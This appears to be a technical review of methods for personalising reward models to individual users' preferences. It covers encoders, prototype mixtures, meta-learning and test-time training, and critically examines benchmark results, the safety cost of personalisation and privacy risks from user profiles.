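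The encoder doesn't give a single value for z. It gives a bell curve for each entry, which should be wide when the choices reveal little. At each training step, the method takes one person's choices, draws a z from the encoder's bell curves, and uses it to predict what that person chose. It then adjusts both networks to increase

average log probability of the person's choices, given z − distance between the encoder's bell curves and a standard one

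The second term penalises the encoder for moving z away from the standard bell curve, so moving it is worthwhile only if the predictions improve enough to outweigh the penalty. The method uses this penalty to limit the influence of a few choices.

For a new user, the developers run the encoder on that person's choices without further training. Poddar and colleagues need to know which choices came from the same person, but not who that person is. They also use the width of the bell curves to pick the questions that would reveal the most about a user's taste.

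Users' choices don't fix the scale of the reward scores, so the model may score two responses 0.7 apart for one user and 7 apart for another. When developers train a single system to adapt to both users, the second user has ten times the influence. Poddar and colleagues address this problem with a method that keeps everyone's rewards within the same bounds.

The encoder can also fail by giving everyone nearly the same bell curves. The reward model then learns to ignore z and becomes a pooled model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to reading each user's few choices in isolation. The successor method it proposes combines an encoder with shared reward features.

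The new encoder turns each past choice into its own bell curve, with a mean μᵢ and a variance sᵢ². It then combines them so that more certain choices count for more:

user's mean = sum of (μᵢ / sᵢ²) / sum of (1 / sᵢ²)

user's variance = 1 / sum of (1 / sᵢ²)

Each shared feature also has a bell curve representing the kind of user who cares about it. The closer a user's curve is to a feature's, in both mean and width, the more weight that feature gets. The method computes the weights directly from these curves, so it again needs no training for a new user.

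Lee and colleagues want the model to be less certain about people whose choices conflict, but the variance formula doesn't do this. If two choices have means of −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1, the combined variance is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if both choices had a mean of 0. Conflicting choices can widen the user's curve only if the encoder gives each of them a large variance.

A later step partly makes up for this. Conflicting choices can leave a user's mean halfway between several features, which then share the weight. If those features differ on a pair of responses, the loss pulls the prediction towards 50%. Suppose two features have equal weight, and one scores response A 3 points higher while the other scores B 1 point higher. The average gap of 1 would normally give a 73% chance of choosing A, but the adjusted prediction is 65%. The adjustment changes how strongly each choice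 affects training, but never which response the model ranks higher.

### Past choices as text

A language model can also read a person's past choices in its prompt. This represents the user's taste as text, and a new user needs only a few choices to start. Some methods shorten the history first. PLUS, for example, trains a model to summarise what the user likes. *SynthesizeMe*, as *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes it, writes a persona from the user's choices. A language model with that persona in its prompt then compares responses two at a time in a knockout tournament, so the method picks a winner without scoring each response.

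In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models that are given a user's past choices use the information about which response the user chose. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history and left the text unchanged. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. The history did affect the models, since on one dataset it raised accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new examples was only 53%. The models may have learned to recognise users by the questions in their history, which would help them memorise the training answers without learning what each user prefers.

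The test is limited because it used small models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and simulated users. Reversing every label also creates a strange user, who prefers the worse answer even where almost everyone agrees, so a good model probably shouldn't change all of its predictions. Still, 14% is very low for a model that is supposed to learn from these labels.

Barreto and colleagues found a similar weakness in much larger models from 2024. Given ten choices by a simulated user, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o predicted the user's other choices no better than chance, while the reward-feature model was right about 70% of the time. However, each simulated user liked or disliked 13 features at random, including the number of adverbs. A language model's knowledge of what people tend to want doesn't help predict random preferences, but it might help predict a real person's.

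### Learning to adapt quickly

Meta-learning trains a model to be easy to adapt later. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) apply it to reward features. They look for starting weights that give good predictions for almost anyone after a few training steps.

The method divides each known user's choices into two sets. In the inner loop, it starts from the shared weights w₀ and takes a few steps using only the first set:

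user's weights = w₀ − step size × slope of the loss on the first set

In the outer loop, the method tests these weights on the second set and adjusts both w₀ and the features so that the same few steps would have produced better weights. LoRe chooses features that work well once the weights fit a person's choices, while Cai and colleagues also train w₀ and the features to help the weights get there in a few steps. For a new user, only the inner loop runs. Because it has only a few steps, a handful of choices can't move the weights very far from w₀.

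Cai and colleagues also give extra influence to users whose choices the model predicts badly, so that it works for people with unusual tastes too. But careless users' choices are also hard to predict, so the method may give those users extra influence as well.

Wang and colleagues, who ran the label-swapping test, use a faster form of adaptation called test-time training. They store a user's taste in a few of the language model's internal weights, which change as the model reads the person's past choices. Let k be the vector that represents a response inside the model. For each past choice, the update is

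W ← W + η × v × (k_chosen − k_rejected)

where η is the step size and v is a direction that the model links to higher scores. (The difference in brackets is a row of numbers and v is a column, so their product is a table of the same shape as W.) In the single-layer case that Wang and colleagues analyse, this raises the score of new responses that resemble the ones a user chose and lowers the score of those that resemble the ones they rejected.

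The method is therefore another form of weighted features, in which a user's weights are the sum of the feature differences between their chosen and rejected responses. In the detail and brevity example, choosing A over B would add a multiple of (0.5, −0.6) to someone's weights, which is the same direction as the training step described earlier. An ordinary training step is smaller when the model already predicted the choice, but this one is always the same size, so ten similar choices have ten times the effect of one.

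In the single-layer case, swapping the labels in a user's history exactly reverses the adjustment. In the experiments, swapping them changed 78% of the predictions that had been correct. This figure doesn't show that the model uses the labels correctly, because the formula makes it respond to them, but the formula does fix the fault that Wang and colleagues found. For a new user, the model processes their past choices once and doesn't have to process them again.

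### How many comparisons does each person need?

The number of choices needed to identify a new user's type depends heavily on how consistent people are. Suppose the user is equally likely to be like either of the two people from the start of this section, who choose A over B 67% and 28% of the time. After one choice, the best guess about the user's type is right 69% of the time. After five choices on similar pairs, it is right 83% of the time, and after 15, 94%. If one type always chose A and the other always chose B, a single choice would be enough.

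Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how the number of comparisons grows with the complexity of the model. Let D be the number of entries in the embedding, the vector that represents each output, and K the number of prototypes. If N known users each make n comparisons, PAL-A's error on new pairs exceeds that of the best possible PAL-A model by at most an amount that grows like

√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nn))

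ignoring constants and logarithms. Once the number of users reaches the order of D², this simplifies to √(K/n). The comparisons needed from each person then grow in proportion to K and no longer depend on D. Without prototypes, they grow with D, according to an earlier bound that Ramya Korlakai Vinayak, one of PAL's authors, published with three other researchers in 2022. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers and five prototypes, the difference is a factor of 200.

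The users share the cost of learning the function f and the prototypes, so each has to supply only enough choices to fix their own K weights. For a new user who makes n comparisons, the bound is

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K/n)

The first part comes from errors in what the model learned from known users, and more choices by the new user cannot reduce it.

The proof assumes that f is linear, that K is smaller than both N and D, that the parameters and the loss are bounded, and that the loss doesn't change abruptly. It also assumes that every comparison is between two outputs drawn independently and evenly from all directions in the embedding space. Real comparisons are between two responses to the same prompt, which usually resemble each other, so each comparison may provide less information than the theorem assumes.

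"Enough users" is also a demanding condition. With 1,000 numbers per embedding, D² is a million, while Pick-a-Pic had 6,394 users when its makers described it. Real outputs probably vary in far fewer than 1,000 important ways, so the method may work with many fewer users than the theorem requires. But the theorem doesn't prove this, and it doesn't show how well a few prototypes can describe real tastes.

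### More people or more answers from each?

Barreto and colleagues ask how developers should divide a fixed number of comparisons among annotators. They derive a bound on the difference between a model's loss on the training data and its loss across the whole population. For N annotators who make n choices each, the bound is

(1 / 3N) × [g + √(g² + 18gN × (within/n + between))]

Here "within" is how much the loss varies from one choice to the next for the same person, and "between" is how much the average loss varies from person to person. The number g depends on how confident the developers want to be, and is 3.7 for 95% confidence.

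Collecting more choices from each person reduces only the "within" part of the bound. If the group of annotators is fixed, some error remains however many questions they answer, because the group may not represent everyone else. Recruiting more people reduces both parts, so the bound is lowest when every choice comes from a different person.

With a budget of 10,000 choices, a "within" of 0.2 and a "between" of 0.02, the bound is 0.054 for 100 people making 100 choices each, 0.018 for 1,000 people making ten each, and 0.013 for 10,000 people making one each. With 100 people, even an unlimited number of choices from each would lower the bound only to 0.053.

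However, the bound covers only how reliably the training loss reflects performance on everyone. It doesn't show that a model could learn people's tastes from one choice each, since the model would never see how one person's choices on different pairs are related. To apply their theory to new users, Barreto and colleagues must assume that each user supplies some extra choices for fitting that user's weights. In the example, increasing the number of people from 100 to 1,000 brings most of the improvement and still leaves ten choices from each, so developers should probably recruit widely but ask everyone more than one question.

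Experiments give a rough idea of how many comparisons new users have had to provide:

| Method | Disagreement in the data | Comparisons per new user | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Constructed: some users want long Reddit summaries, others short ones | 20 | About as accurate as for known users |
| PAL | Constructed: simulated ideal points | 40 | About as accurate as for known users |
| Reward features | Constructed: 13 random likes and dislikes | 30 | Only slight gains from more |
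| LoRe | Constructed: mixtures of ten reward models | 9 | Accuracy rose steadily with more |
| LoRe | Real: Reddit annotators | 50 | Accuracy rose steadily with more |
| LoRe | Real: PRISM participants | About 4 on average | Accuracy rose steadily with more |

In all the constructed datasets, the users follow their assigned tastes without mistakes or changes of mind. Real people with equally complex tastes would probably need more than 20 to 40 comparisons.

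### Getting more from each answer

Choosing questions carefully can reduce the number a new user has to answer. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes PReF, a weighted-features method that picks each question based on the person's earlier answers. For example, once someone has chosen between a detailed summary and a brief one, a pair that differs in tone would reveal more than another pair that differs in detail. PReF needs 10 to 20 answers to determine a user's weights, but it does better than a standard reward model after only five.

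Better starting assumptions also help. CODuel, a method from *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), fits several bell curves to the weights of earlier users, each representing a group. It assumes a new user probably belongs to one of these groups and updates its estimate after every choice. It also reserves some probability for people unlike anyone seen before. After n completed sessions, this probability is at least α/(α + n), where the developers choose α. With α = 1, it would be at least 1% after 99 sessions. CODuel can therefore fit users outside the range of earlier ones, which PAL can't, although it can't represent a taste that its features don't measure. It sometimes shows a less appealing pair if the user's answer should lead to better responses later in the session.

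*PerSPL* (2026) describes a way to get more training data from a user's first few choices. The model learns the user's taste from those choices, labels other responses as that user would probably judge them, and trains again on both the choices and the new labels. Because scores have no fixed zero point, the responses to one prompt may all score higher than the responses to another without being any better, which can lead to wrong labels. PerSPL reduces this problem by subtracting each pair's average score from both scores in the pair. The added labels are the model's predictions, so if it learns the wrong taste from the first few choices, further training can reinforce the mistake.

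## Do per-person models predict real people's choices better?

When real people made the choices, the published gains from per-person models over pooled ones range from less than half a percentage point to about eight points, and the largest gain may be partly due to how the researchers split their data. The gains can reach 20 to 35 points when researchers assign preferences to users by a rule.

### Real choices between Reddit summaries

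Li and colleagues trained one pooled reward model and four per-person models on the choices of the ten most active annotators in OpenAI's Reddit data. They tested all five on 4,921 new comparisons by the same ten people and 11,373 by annotators who were not in the training data. As before, α is the weight of the personal predictions in training.

| Reward model | Ten seen annotators | Unseen annotators |
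|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60.27% | 59.20% |
| A vector for each person, α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 60.65% |
| A vector for each person, α = 1 | 58.59% | 57.10% |
| Mixtures of five vectors, α = 0.5 | 59.66% | 59.90% |
| Mixtures of five vectors, α = 1 | 58.79% | 59.94% |

The best per-person model scored 1.45 points higher than the ordinary pooled model on the ten annotators in its training data, and also 1.45 points higher on annotators it wasn't trained on. Learning individual preferences can't explain the second gain, because the model gives every new annotator the same generic vector and so works as a pooled model for them. Something else must have made it better than the ordinary pooled model, and that could also account for the whole gain on the ten seen annotators.

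The 1.45-point difference could come from the generic half of the training loss, which Li and colleagues describe as a safeguard against overfitting. It could also be chance, since it amounts to only 71 of the 4,921 comparisons and the table has a single result for each model.

The other rows are also evidence against the models having learned individual tastes. Both models with α = 1 did worse than the pooled model on seen annotators, the people whose tastes they were supposed to learn. The two mixture models did worse than the pooled model on seen annotators but better on unseen ones, although learning individual tastes should help more with seen annotators. Li and colleagues also tested a per-person version of DPO, and its best variant gained 0.85 points on seen annotators and 0.98 on unseen ones.

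A simple check would be to score the ten annotators' comparisons again with the generic vector. If accuracy stayed at 61.7%, the personal vectors would not be improving predictions. The published results don't include this check.

The preprint of PAL, a model that describes each person as a mixture of prototypes, uses the same data. Chen and colleagues predicted 59.28% of seen annotators' choices with one prototype, which is equivalent to a pooled model, and 59.66% with five. For unseen annotators, whom the model treated as average, accuracy rose from 59.20% to 59.45%. The gain was therefore 0.13 points larger for seen annotators. Only that difference could reflect knowledge of particular people, and it is about the size of the variation between training runs. With ten prototypes, accuracy was slightly lower than with five for both groups.

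These results are only weak evidence that people have similar tastes in summaries, since OpenAI's training of the annotators may have removed most of the differences. The models also predicted choices poorly overall. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, so the best possible pooled model would be at least 72% accurate. Models near 60% could therefore have gained at least ten points without using any information about individuals. Since they missed much of what annotators like in common, they may also have missed how their tastes differ.

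### The same kind of data with assigned preferences

For the version of PAL presented at a conference in 2025, Chen and colleagues changed the Reddit experiment to use data in which summary length determines every preference. Most users always prefer the longer summary, and the rest always prefer the shorter one.

A pooled model trained with DPO predicted 58.9% of seen users' choices on these data, and PAL predicted 92.8%. Li and colleagues' per-person DPO predicted 91.0%, 32 points more than pooled DPO. On the annotators' real choices, that method had gained less than one point over pooled DPO.

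The rule makes a large gain almost inevitable. Because every user follows it consistently, a per-person model can reach 100% accuracy, while a pooled model can do no better than the majority's share of the choices. One answer is enough to identify a user's group, and a word count is then enough to predict every later choice. The experiment does show that both methods can find a strong, simple difference between users, which makes it less likely that a basic fault caused their failure on the real choices.

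PAL's lead was much larger for unseen users, at 91.6% against 55.3% for per-person DPO. The paper's abstract reports this as a 36% improvement on the Reddit summary data without mentioning that the users' preferences were assigned. PAL had seen ten choices from each new user, while per-person DPO had seen none, and most of the gap therefore comes from having any information about the new user. Being able to use those choices is a real advantage of PAL's design, but the result doesn't show that PAL learns taste better from the same information.

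### Other constructed users

Pick-a-Filter is a similar test with pictures. Chen and colleagues added colour filters to images from Pick-a-Pic and divided the users into two groups, each preferring a different tint. They could vary how many of the pairs had filters. At the strongest setting, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, and a pooled model predicted 75.4%. As with summary length, the researchers knew what the difference was and made it easy to see. Real users might differ over composition or mood, which an image model may represent much less clearly than an orange tint.

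Simulated users of chatbots are harder for the models to learn. Two common benchmarks, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, build their users from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses that GPT-4 rated on several qualities. UF-P-2 has one user who always prefers the more helpful response and one who always prefers the more honest response. UF-P-4 adds a user who prefers the response that follows instructions better and one who prefers the more truthful response. A third benchmark, PersonalLLM, builds each user from a different weighted combination of ten existing reward models.

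Wang and colleagues, who developed the test-time training method, compared nine reward models on all three. Each model saw four of a user's earlier choices. These are some of the results with the smaller of two language models, which has half a billion parameters:

| Reward model | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
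| Encoder (variational preference learning) | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| Meta-learned weights | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

The pooled model scored 49.9% on UF-P-2, as we would expect if the two users disagree on every pair. The benchmark is therefore a clean test of whether a model can identify the user. Six of the eight per-person methods stayed below 54%, even though there were only two users to tell apart and neither ever made a mistake. A method that fails here with four choices per user is unlikely to succeed with four choices from a real person.

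Success on these benchmarks is weaker evidence than failure, because their users are simulated. UF-P uses no human preferences, and "prefers honesty to helpfulness" may not describe how any real user chooses. PersonalLLM's users are more varied, but only in the ways that ten reward models differ, and developers usually train such models on choices pooled from many people.

Image researchers have gone furthest in this direction. *PreferThinker* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) created 80,000 simulated users by drawing likes and dislikes at random from five visual elements, such as art style, colour and saturation. An image generator produced pictures to match each user's profile. The team asked 100 people which visual elements mattered most to them, but nobody chose between the images. A model trained on these data learns to recover the profile used in the prompt.

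### What Personalized RewardBench measures

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, uses 2,830 questions from real people, each from a different user, along with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those wishes and another designed to avoid them. Five annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5. For how well they met the user's wishes, the first kind averaged about 4.9 and the second about 1.5.

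The best reward model picked the right answer 75.9% of the time in its best subject area, lifestyle and personal development. In the main test, the models saw only the question and the answers, with no information about the user. The figure therefore measures how often an answer that suits one person also looks better in general, although the paper presents it as a sign that reward models struggle with personalisation. The models could succeed partly because the answers also differed in general quality. In the society and culture questions, annotators gave the answers that suited the user 4.97 for helpfulness and the others 4.30.

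When the team gave Gemini 3 Flash the list of the user's wishes, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. So the hard part of the task is inferring those wishes from the user's history.

The effects of adding that history were mixed. The team trained five kinds of reward model with and without a description of the user. In models built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, the description raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons. With a 3-billion-parameter one, it lowered the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on lifestyle questions from 71.2% to 68.6%, and the larger model with a description reached only 60.3%.

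PAL did worse than the ordinary model in almost every case. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so the team had to replace PAL's learned weights with a network that predicts them from the user's earlier posts. The users also never compared the answers themselves. The benchmark can therefore show only whether a model applies stated wishes, not whether it learns taste from choices.

### Real choices by 631 Pick-a-Pic users

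The largest gain in predicting real choices comes from PAT, a weighted-features model for images described in *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026). An AI model labelled 50,000 images for about 512 visual attributes, and a neural network compressed these attributes into 50 dimensions. A scoring network, called the evaluator, then learned to rate any image on each dimension. Each user has 50 weights, one per dimension.

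The team took the 631 users with the most choices in Pick-a-Pic's training data, held out 50 pairs from each for testing and fitted the weights to the rest. The mean accuracies, over three random splits, separate the effect of personal weights from that of further training for the evaluator:

| Weights | Evaluator fixed | Evaluator also trained on these users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| One set for everybody | 65.9% | 69.5% |
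| Personal, fitted separately | 74.0% | 76.7% |
| Personal, fitted jointly with a shared part | 74.7% | 77.1% |

Personal weights add about eight points in either column, which is too large a gain to be chance with more than 31,000 test choices. The shared-weights figure of 69.5% is a respectable baseline, since PickScore scored 68.0% on a different set of Pick-a-Pic choices that didn't overlap with its training data.

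Random splits may make per-person models seem better at capturing users' tastes than they are. Consecutive pairs in Pick-a-Pic often share an image, so a user who picks a castle over one picture may then judge the same castle against another. A random split can put the first choice in the training set and the second in the test set. The model can then predict the second choice from the user's earlier judgment of that castle rather than from the user's general taste.

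Bai and colleagues don't say whether they kept pairs from the same prompt together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, most test pairs would share an image with a training pair. If a user has 110 pairs and 60 go into training, for example, a test pair in the middle of a run shares an image with the pair before it and the pair after it, and there is about an 80% chance that at least one of those two is in the training set.

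Images that recur across choices would help personal weights more than weights shared by everyone. One person's 50 weights are fitted to 60 choices, many of them about the same few pictures, so they can come close to memorising that person's favourites, which 50 shared weights can't do for 631 people.

The PAL preprint reports that 10,587 pairs in the test set of Pick-a-Pic's larger second version were already in the first version's training or validation data. A PAL model trained on the first version predicted 79.3% of these pairs but only 70.0% of the others. A PAL model trained on the second version's own training data scored 68.7% on the overlapping pairs, so they weren't easier, and the overlap itself raised accuracy by about ten points. Sharing one image with a training pair should matter less than repeating the whole pair, but even a third of that effect would be a large part of PAT's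 gain.

Users with only 11 to 20 training pairs also gained at least 5.5 points, which is a large gain from fitting 50 weights to so few choices. This could be because tastes differ along only a few dimensions, or because the training choices closely resembled the test ones.

A user's usual topics can also look like a personal preference. Pick-a-Pic users write their own prompts, so someone who only makes portraits may get a high weight for facial detail even if they care no more about it than other users would in a portrait. The per-person model would predict that user's choices better, but a pooled model that made fuller use of the prompt could do the same.

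Despite both problems, the 77% is useful for an app that predicts a user's next choice within a session, because the app will often have data on earlier choices with the same prompt and one of the two images. But the figure doesn't measure how well the weights would work on prompts about a new subject. Researchers could measure that by splitting each user's choices by prompt and testing only on prompts left out of training. The public data are detailed enough to do this without new annotators.

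### PAMELA: many people rating the same images

PAMELA avoids both complications. Maerten and colleagues generated 5,077 images with two recent systems, Flux 2 and Nano Banana, and removed harmful ones by hand. About 2,000 are in the style of artworks and the rest are photographic, with subjects from architecture to food. They varied style and subject separately so that a preference for watercolours could be told apart from a preference for landscapes.

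Participants saw one image at a time with its prompt and rated it on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". They were instructed to judge how beautiful the image was and how much they liked it, preferred it and felt drawn to it. Each image received about 15 ratings, and each person rated 365 images on average. Participants didn't write the prompts, so differences between their ratings can't come from what they asked for.

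The final dataset has 69,904 ratings from 199 people. The 914 test images don't appear in the training set. Their ratings come from 82 people whose other ratings were used to train the model and 27 new people.

The model combines the image, the prompt, a description of the image's style and content, the person's demographic details and a learned vector for each known person. It predicts the person's rating of the image, and the team counts one image as preferred to another if the person rated it higher. For a new person, the model uses 15 images they have rated to find the five known people with the most similar tastes, then mixes those people's vectors. The team also trained the model on two older collections of ratings, one of artworks and one of photographs.

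For new people, PAMELA's model ranked 66.3% of image pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for HPS v3, the best pooled model in the test. The comparison favors PAMELA's model because it had trained on the same kind of images and ratings from the same slider, while the team used HPS v3 as released.

The two-point lead also depends on using 15 rated images per new person. With 5 or 10 images, accuracy was 63.7% to 64.7%, and with 20 or 25 it was 64.7% to 65.1%. More information about a person shouldn't make predictions worse, so some of the peak at 15 is probably luck. The team also reports these comparisons on the test set itself.

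A better way to isolate the value of knowing the person is to remove parts of the model and train it again. These figures average over PAMELA and the two older collections:

| Model | Seen people | Unseen people |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| Without demographic details | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Without personal vectors | 71.2% | 71.9% |

Personal vectors raised accuracy by two points for people in the training data, so the model does learn something about individuals from their ratings. They lowered it by 1.3 points for new people, who were assigned the vectors of similar people. Maerten and colleagues suggest that a model without personal vectors does better on new people because it relies more on demographic details, which are available for them too. Demographic details changed the full model's accuracy by less than a point in either direction.

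### When two people disagree

On many pairs, almost everyone prefers the same image, so average accuracy can obscure the benefit of a per-person model. Maerten and colleagues therefore also tested their model on conflict pairs, where two people prefer different images. A pooled model makes the same prediction for both people, so it is right about only one of them and its accuracy on these pairs is always 50%.

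PAMELA's model correctly predicted 61.4% of 71,700 choices by people in its training data and 55.2% of 13,000 choices by people outside it. The first result is the clearest evidence so far that a reward model can learn real differences in taste and apply them to new images.

The 50% baseline is exact only if each pair splits people evenly. If three people preferred A and two preferred B, and the test counted all five, a pooled model could score 60% by predicting the majority's choice. The paper doesn't explain how the team counted such cases, and it gives no conflict-pair result for HPS v3 or for the model without personal vectors. Either result would show how much of the lead over 50% comes from knowing the person.

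This matters most for unseen people, because their 13,000 choices come from only 27 individuals. If accuracy typically varies by ten points between people, the margin of error on their average is about four points, so 55.2% would be barely distinguishable from 50%. Some of that lead may also come from demographic details rather than the 15 rated images.

If two people agree on 72% of pairs, as the Reddit annotators did, the other 28% are conflict pairs. A gain of 11.4 points on those would raise overall accuracy by about 0.28 × 11.4 = 3.2 points, and a gain of 5.2 points would raise it by about 1.5, provided the model loses no accuracy on the pairs where people agree. The first estimate is close to the two points that personal vectors added for seen people.

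Small differences on the slider account for many of the model's errors. Someone who rates two images 61 and 63 may have no real preference, but the test still counts one of them as preferred. The team then left out pairs whose ratings differed by less than a threshold. As they raised the threshold to about one step on the five-step scale, overall accuracy rose to nearly 80%. HPS v3 improved almost as much, so most of that rise comes from preferences that people share.

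### Do people prefer images made for them?

Maerten and colleagues also tested whether the predictions are good enough to produce pictures that people like more. A language model rewrote each prompt in 20 ways, an image generator drew the results, and the reward model picked the best. They then repeated this up to five times. They did this for six people from the training set, and also with two pooled models, HPS v3 and Q-Align. Participants then compared pairs of images for 18 prompts without knowing how each image was made.

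The team converted the choices to Elo scores, where an option scoring d points above another wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Image | Elo score | Chance of beating the original |
|---|---|---|
| Made for the person judging | 1065 | 57% |
| Made for another participant | 1038 | 53% |
| Original, before any rewriting | 1016 | – |
| Made with HPS v3 | 959 | 42% |
| Made with Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

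People preferred images made for them to images made for somebody else about 54% of the time, which is a small effect in the right direction. Images made for the participant had a 49-point lead over the original images, but images made for another participant had nearly half that lead, so much of the improvement came from a reward model that suits these images better in general.

Six people are too few to show how common the effect is. For its image-making experiments, the team picked people whose ratings were known to diverge, which makes a difference easier to find. All six had rated hundreds of images beforehand, so the experiments didn't test whether the effect holds for new users.

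The study may contain repeated judgments, which would be more valuable than its main result. Each prompt had nine images, which make 36 pairs, so six people judging every pair once for 18 prompts would make 3,888 comparisons. The team collected 7,650, almost twice as many. If the same six people judged most pairs twice, their answers would show how consistent each person is, and so how much of the remaining 46% comes from people changing their answers and how much from the model's error. If other people made the extra comparisons, the study had more judges than the paper suggests.

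PAT's images did better in a similar test, winning 63.0% of comparisons with ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, but the judge was GPT-5.5 rather than a person. Bai and colleagues gave it ten of each user's recorded choices, had it write a profile of the user's taste and asked which image fitted the profile better. Two other personalisation methods won 58.5% and 55.7% with the same judge. PAT's weights and GPT-5.5's profiles therefore tend to favour the same images, which suggests that both capture some regularity in the users' past choices. It is still unknown whether the 631 users would have liked PAT's images more than the ordinary ones.

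## What does personalisation cost, and when is one model enough?

In tests on real people's choices, per-person reward models have added only a few points of accuracy that clearly come from information about the person. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on what developers and users give up for it.

### Comparing methods on real and simulated users

Dong and colleagues measured how much users disagree in each of three datasets, then ran the same methods on all three. The Reddit users are the five most active annotators in OpenAI's summary data. The users in the other two datasets are simulated. In this version of PersonalLLM, each user is an existing reward model, while the users in P-SOUPS have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style.

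| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any dissent | Pairs on which at least 30% dissent | How often each user sides with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |

The team counts someone as a minority user if they side with the majority less than half the time. Only one user qualifies, the eighth in PersonalLLM. That user disagrees with the majority on two thirds of pairs, so most of PersonalLLM's 87% disagreement rate would remain even if the other seven always agreed with each other.

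If all five Reddit annotators judged every pair, the table implies that they split four to one on 22% of pairs and three to two on 27%. A pooled model that always picked the majority's choice would then be right 85% of the time. The team's pooled model reached only 64%, so it too missed much of what the annotators agree on.

These are the accuracies with the most training data:

| Reward model | Reddit | PersonalLLM | P-SOUPS |
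|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model, no further training | 65% | 62% | 51% |
| Pooled | 64% | 74% | 49% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 61% | 72% | 50% |
| Three similar past choices in the prompt | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Encoder (variational preference learning) | 64% | 74% | 62% |
| Group preference optimisation | 59% | 81% | 51% |
| Separate model for each user | 62% | 86% | 80% |
| Learned vector for each user | 68% | 88% | 86% |

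Group preference optimisation uses meta-learning to train a small network that predicts a person's choices from a few earlier ones. The learned vector, proposed by Li and colleagues, was the only method to beat the existing model on the Reddit choices, but it needed plenty of data to do so. With 1,000 training choices instead of 35,000, it scored 57% and separate models scored 56%, both below the pooled model's 59%.

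Average accuracy also doesn't show which users benefit. In a breakdown by user on PersonalLLM, the pooled model predicted only 35% of the minority user's choices. A separate model raised this to 71%, but the learned vector reached only 57%, perhaps because most of its training came from the other seven users. Group preference optimisation reached 81% for the minority user but fell below 50% for two others. The encoder's accuracy was identical to the pooled model's for all eight users, which suggests that its predictions did not depend on the user, although the match could also be a copying error in the table.

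*PAFO* (2026) proposes a training method to help users with uncommon tastes without making predictions worse for everyone else. It warns that sorting users into the wrong groups during training could hide which people the model serves badly.

For new users, the simpler methods improved little, if at all, on the pooled model. On PersonalLLM, the pooled model predicted 74% of a new user's choices. Fine-tuning it on 30 to 300 of that person's choices lowered accuracy to between 71% and 73%, and using the model of the most similar known user gave 73% to 75%. Group preference optimisation reached 83% with 30 choices. However, PersonalLLM's users are simulated, and on real Reddit choices the same method did worse than the pooled model.

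### The personalisation tax

Dong and colleagues use "personalisation tax" for any loss of general ability from adapting to individuals. To measure it, they fine-tuned a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, then tested it on RewardBench.

| Fine-tuned on | Model | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Starting model | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Reddit | Pooled | 87% | 83% | 95% |
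| | Separate for each user | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| PersonalLLM | Pooled | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| | Separate for each user | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| P-SOUPS | Pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| | Separate for each user | 82% | 77% | 76% |

According to the paper's abstract, personalisation can cause up to 20% "safety misalignment". In the table, however, separate models lose at most 10 points on safety, and the pooled model loses more in every column. The damage therefore seems to come from further training on these data, whether or not the model is personalised. P-SOUPS may harm a pooled model most because its users contradict one another, so the model has little to learn from their choices but still changes during training.

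One personalised model, which had the user's ID in its prompt, lost 22 points on safety. It also predicted only 50% of P-SOUPS choices, so it had not learned to tell the users apart.

Separate models trained on real choices showed no loss in performance from personalisation. That is mildly reassuring, although training on choices between Reddit summaries is unlikely to change how a model scores answers to dangerous requests.

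RewardBench also can't detect a problem that appears only when a system trains against the reward model and exploits its errors. Cai and colleagues expect per-person models to be easier to exploit, because each learns from a small and possibly narrow set of choices.

### What a profile gives away

A per-person model needs a record of each user's choices, or numbers derived from them, and this data can reveal personal traits as well as preferences. *RAID* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, describes how an attacker can train a classifier, even a logistic regression, on film ratings from people who have stated their gender, then use it to infer the gender of people who haven't. A user's weights in a reward model summarise similar information, so the same attack might work on them. Researchers could test this with PRISM, which links ratings to participants' backgrounds.

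An attacker may also be able to tell whether a particular comparison was in the training data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) found that language models trained directly on preference pairs with DPO are more vulnerable to this than those trained using only a reward model's scores.

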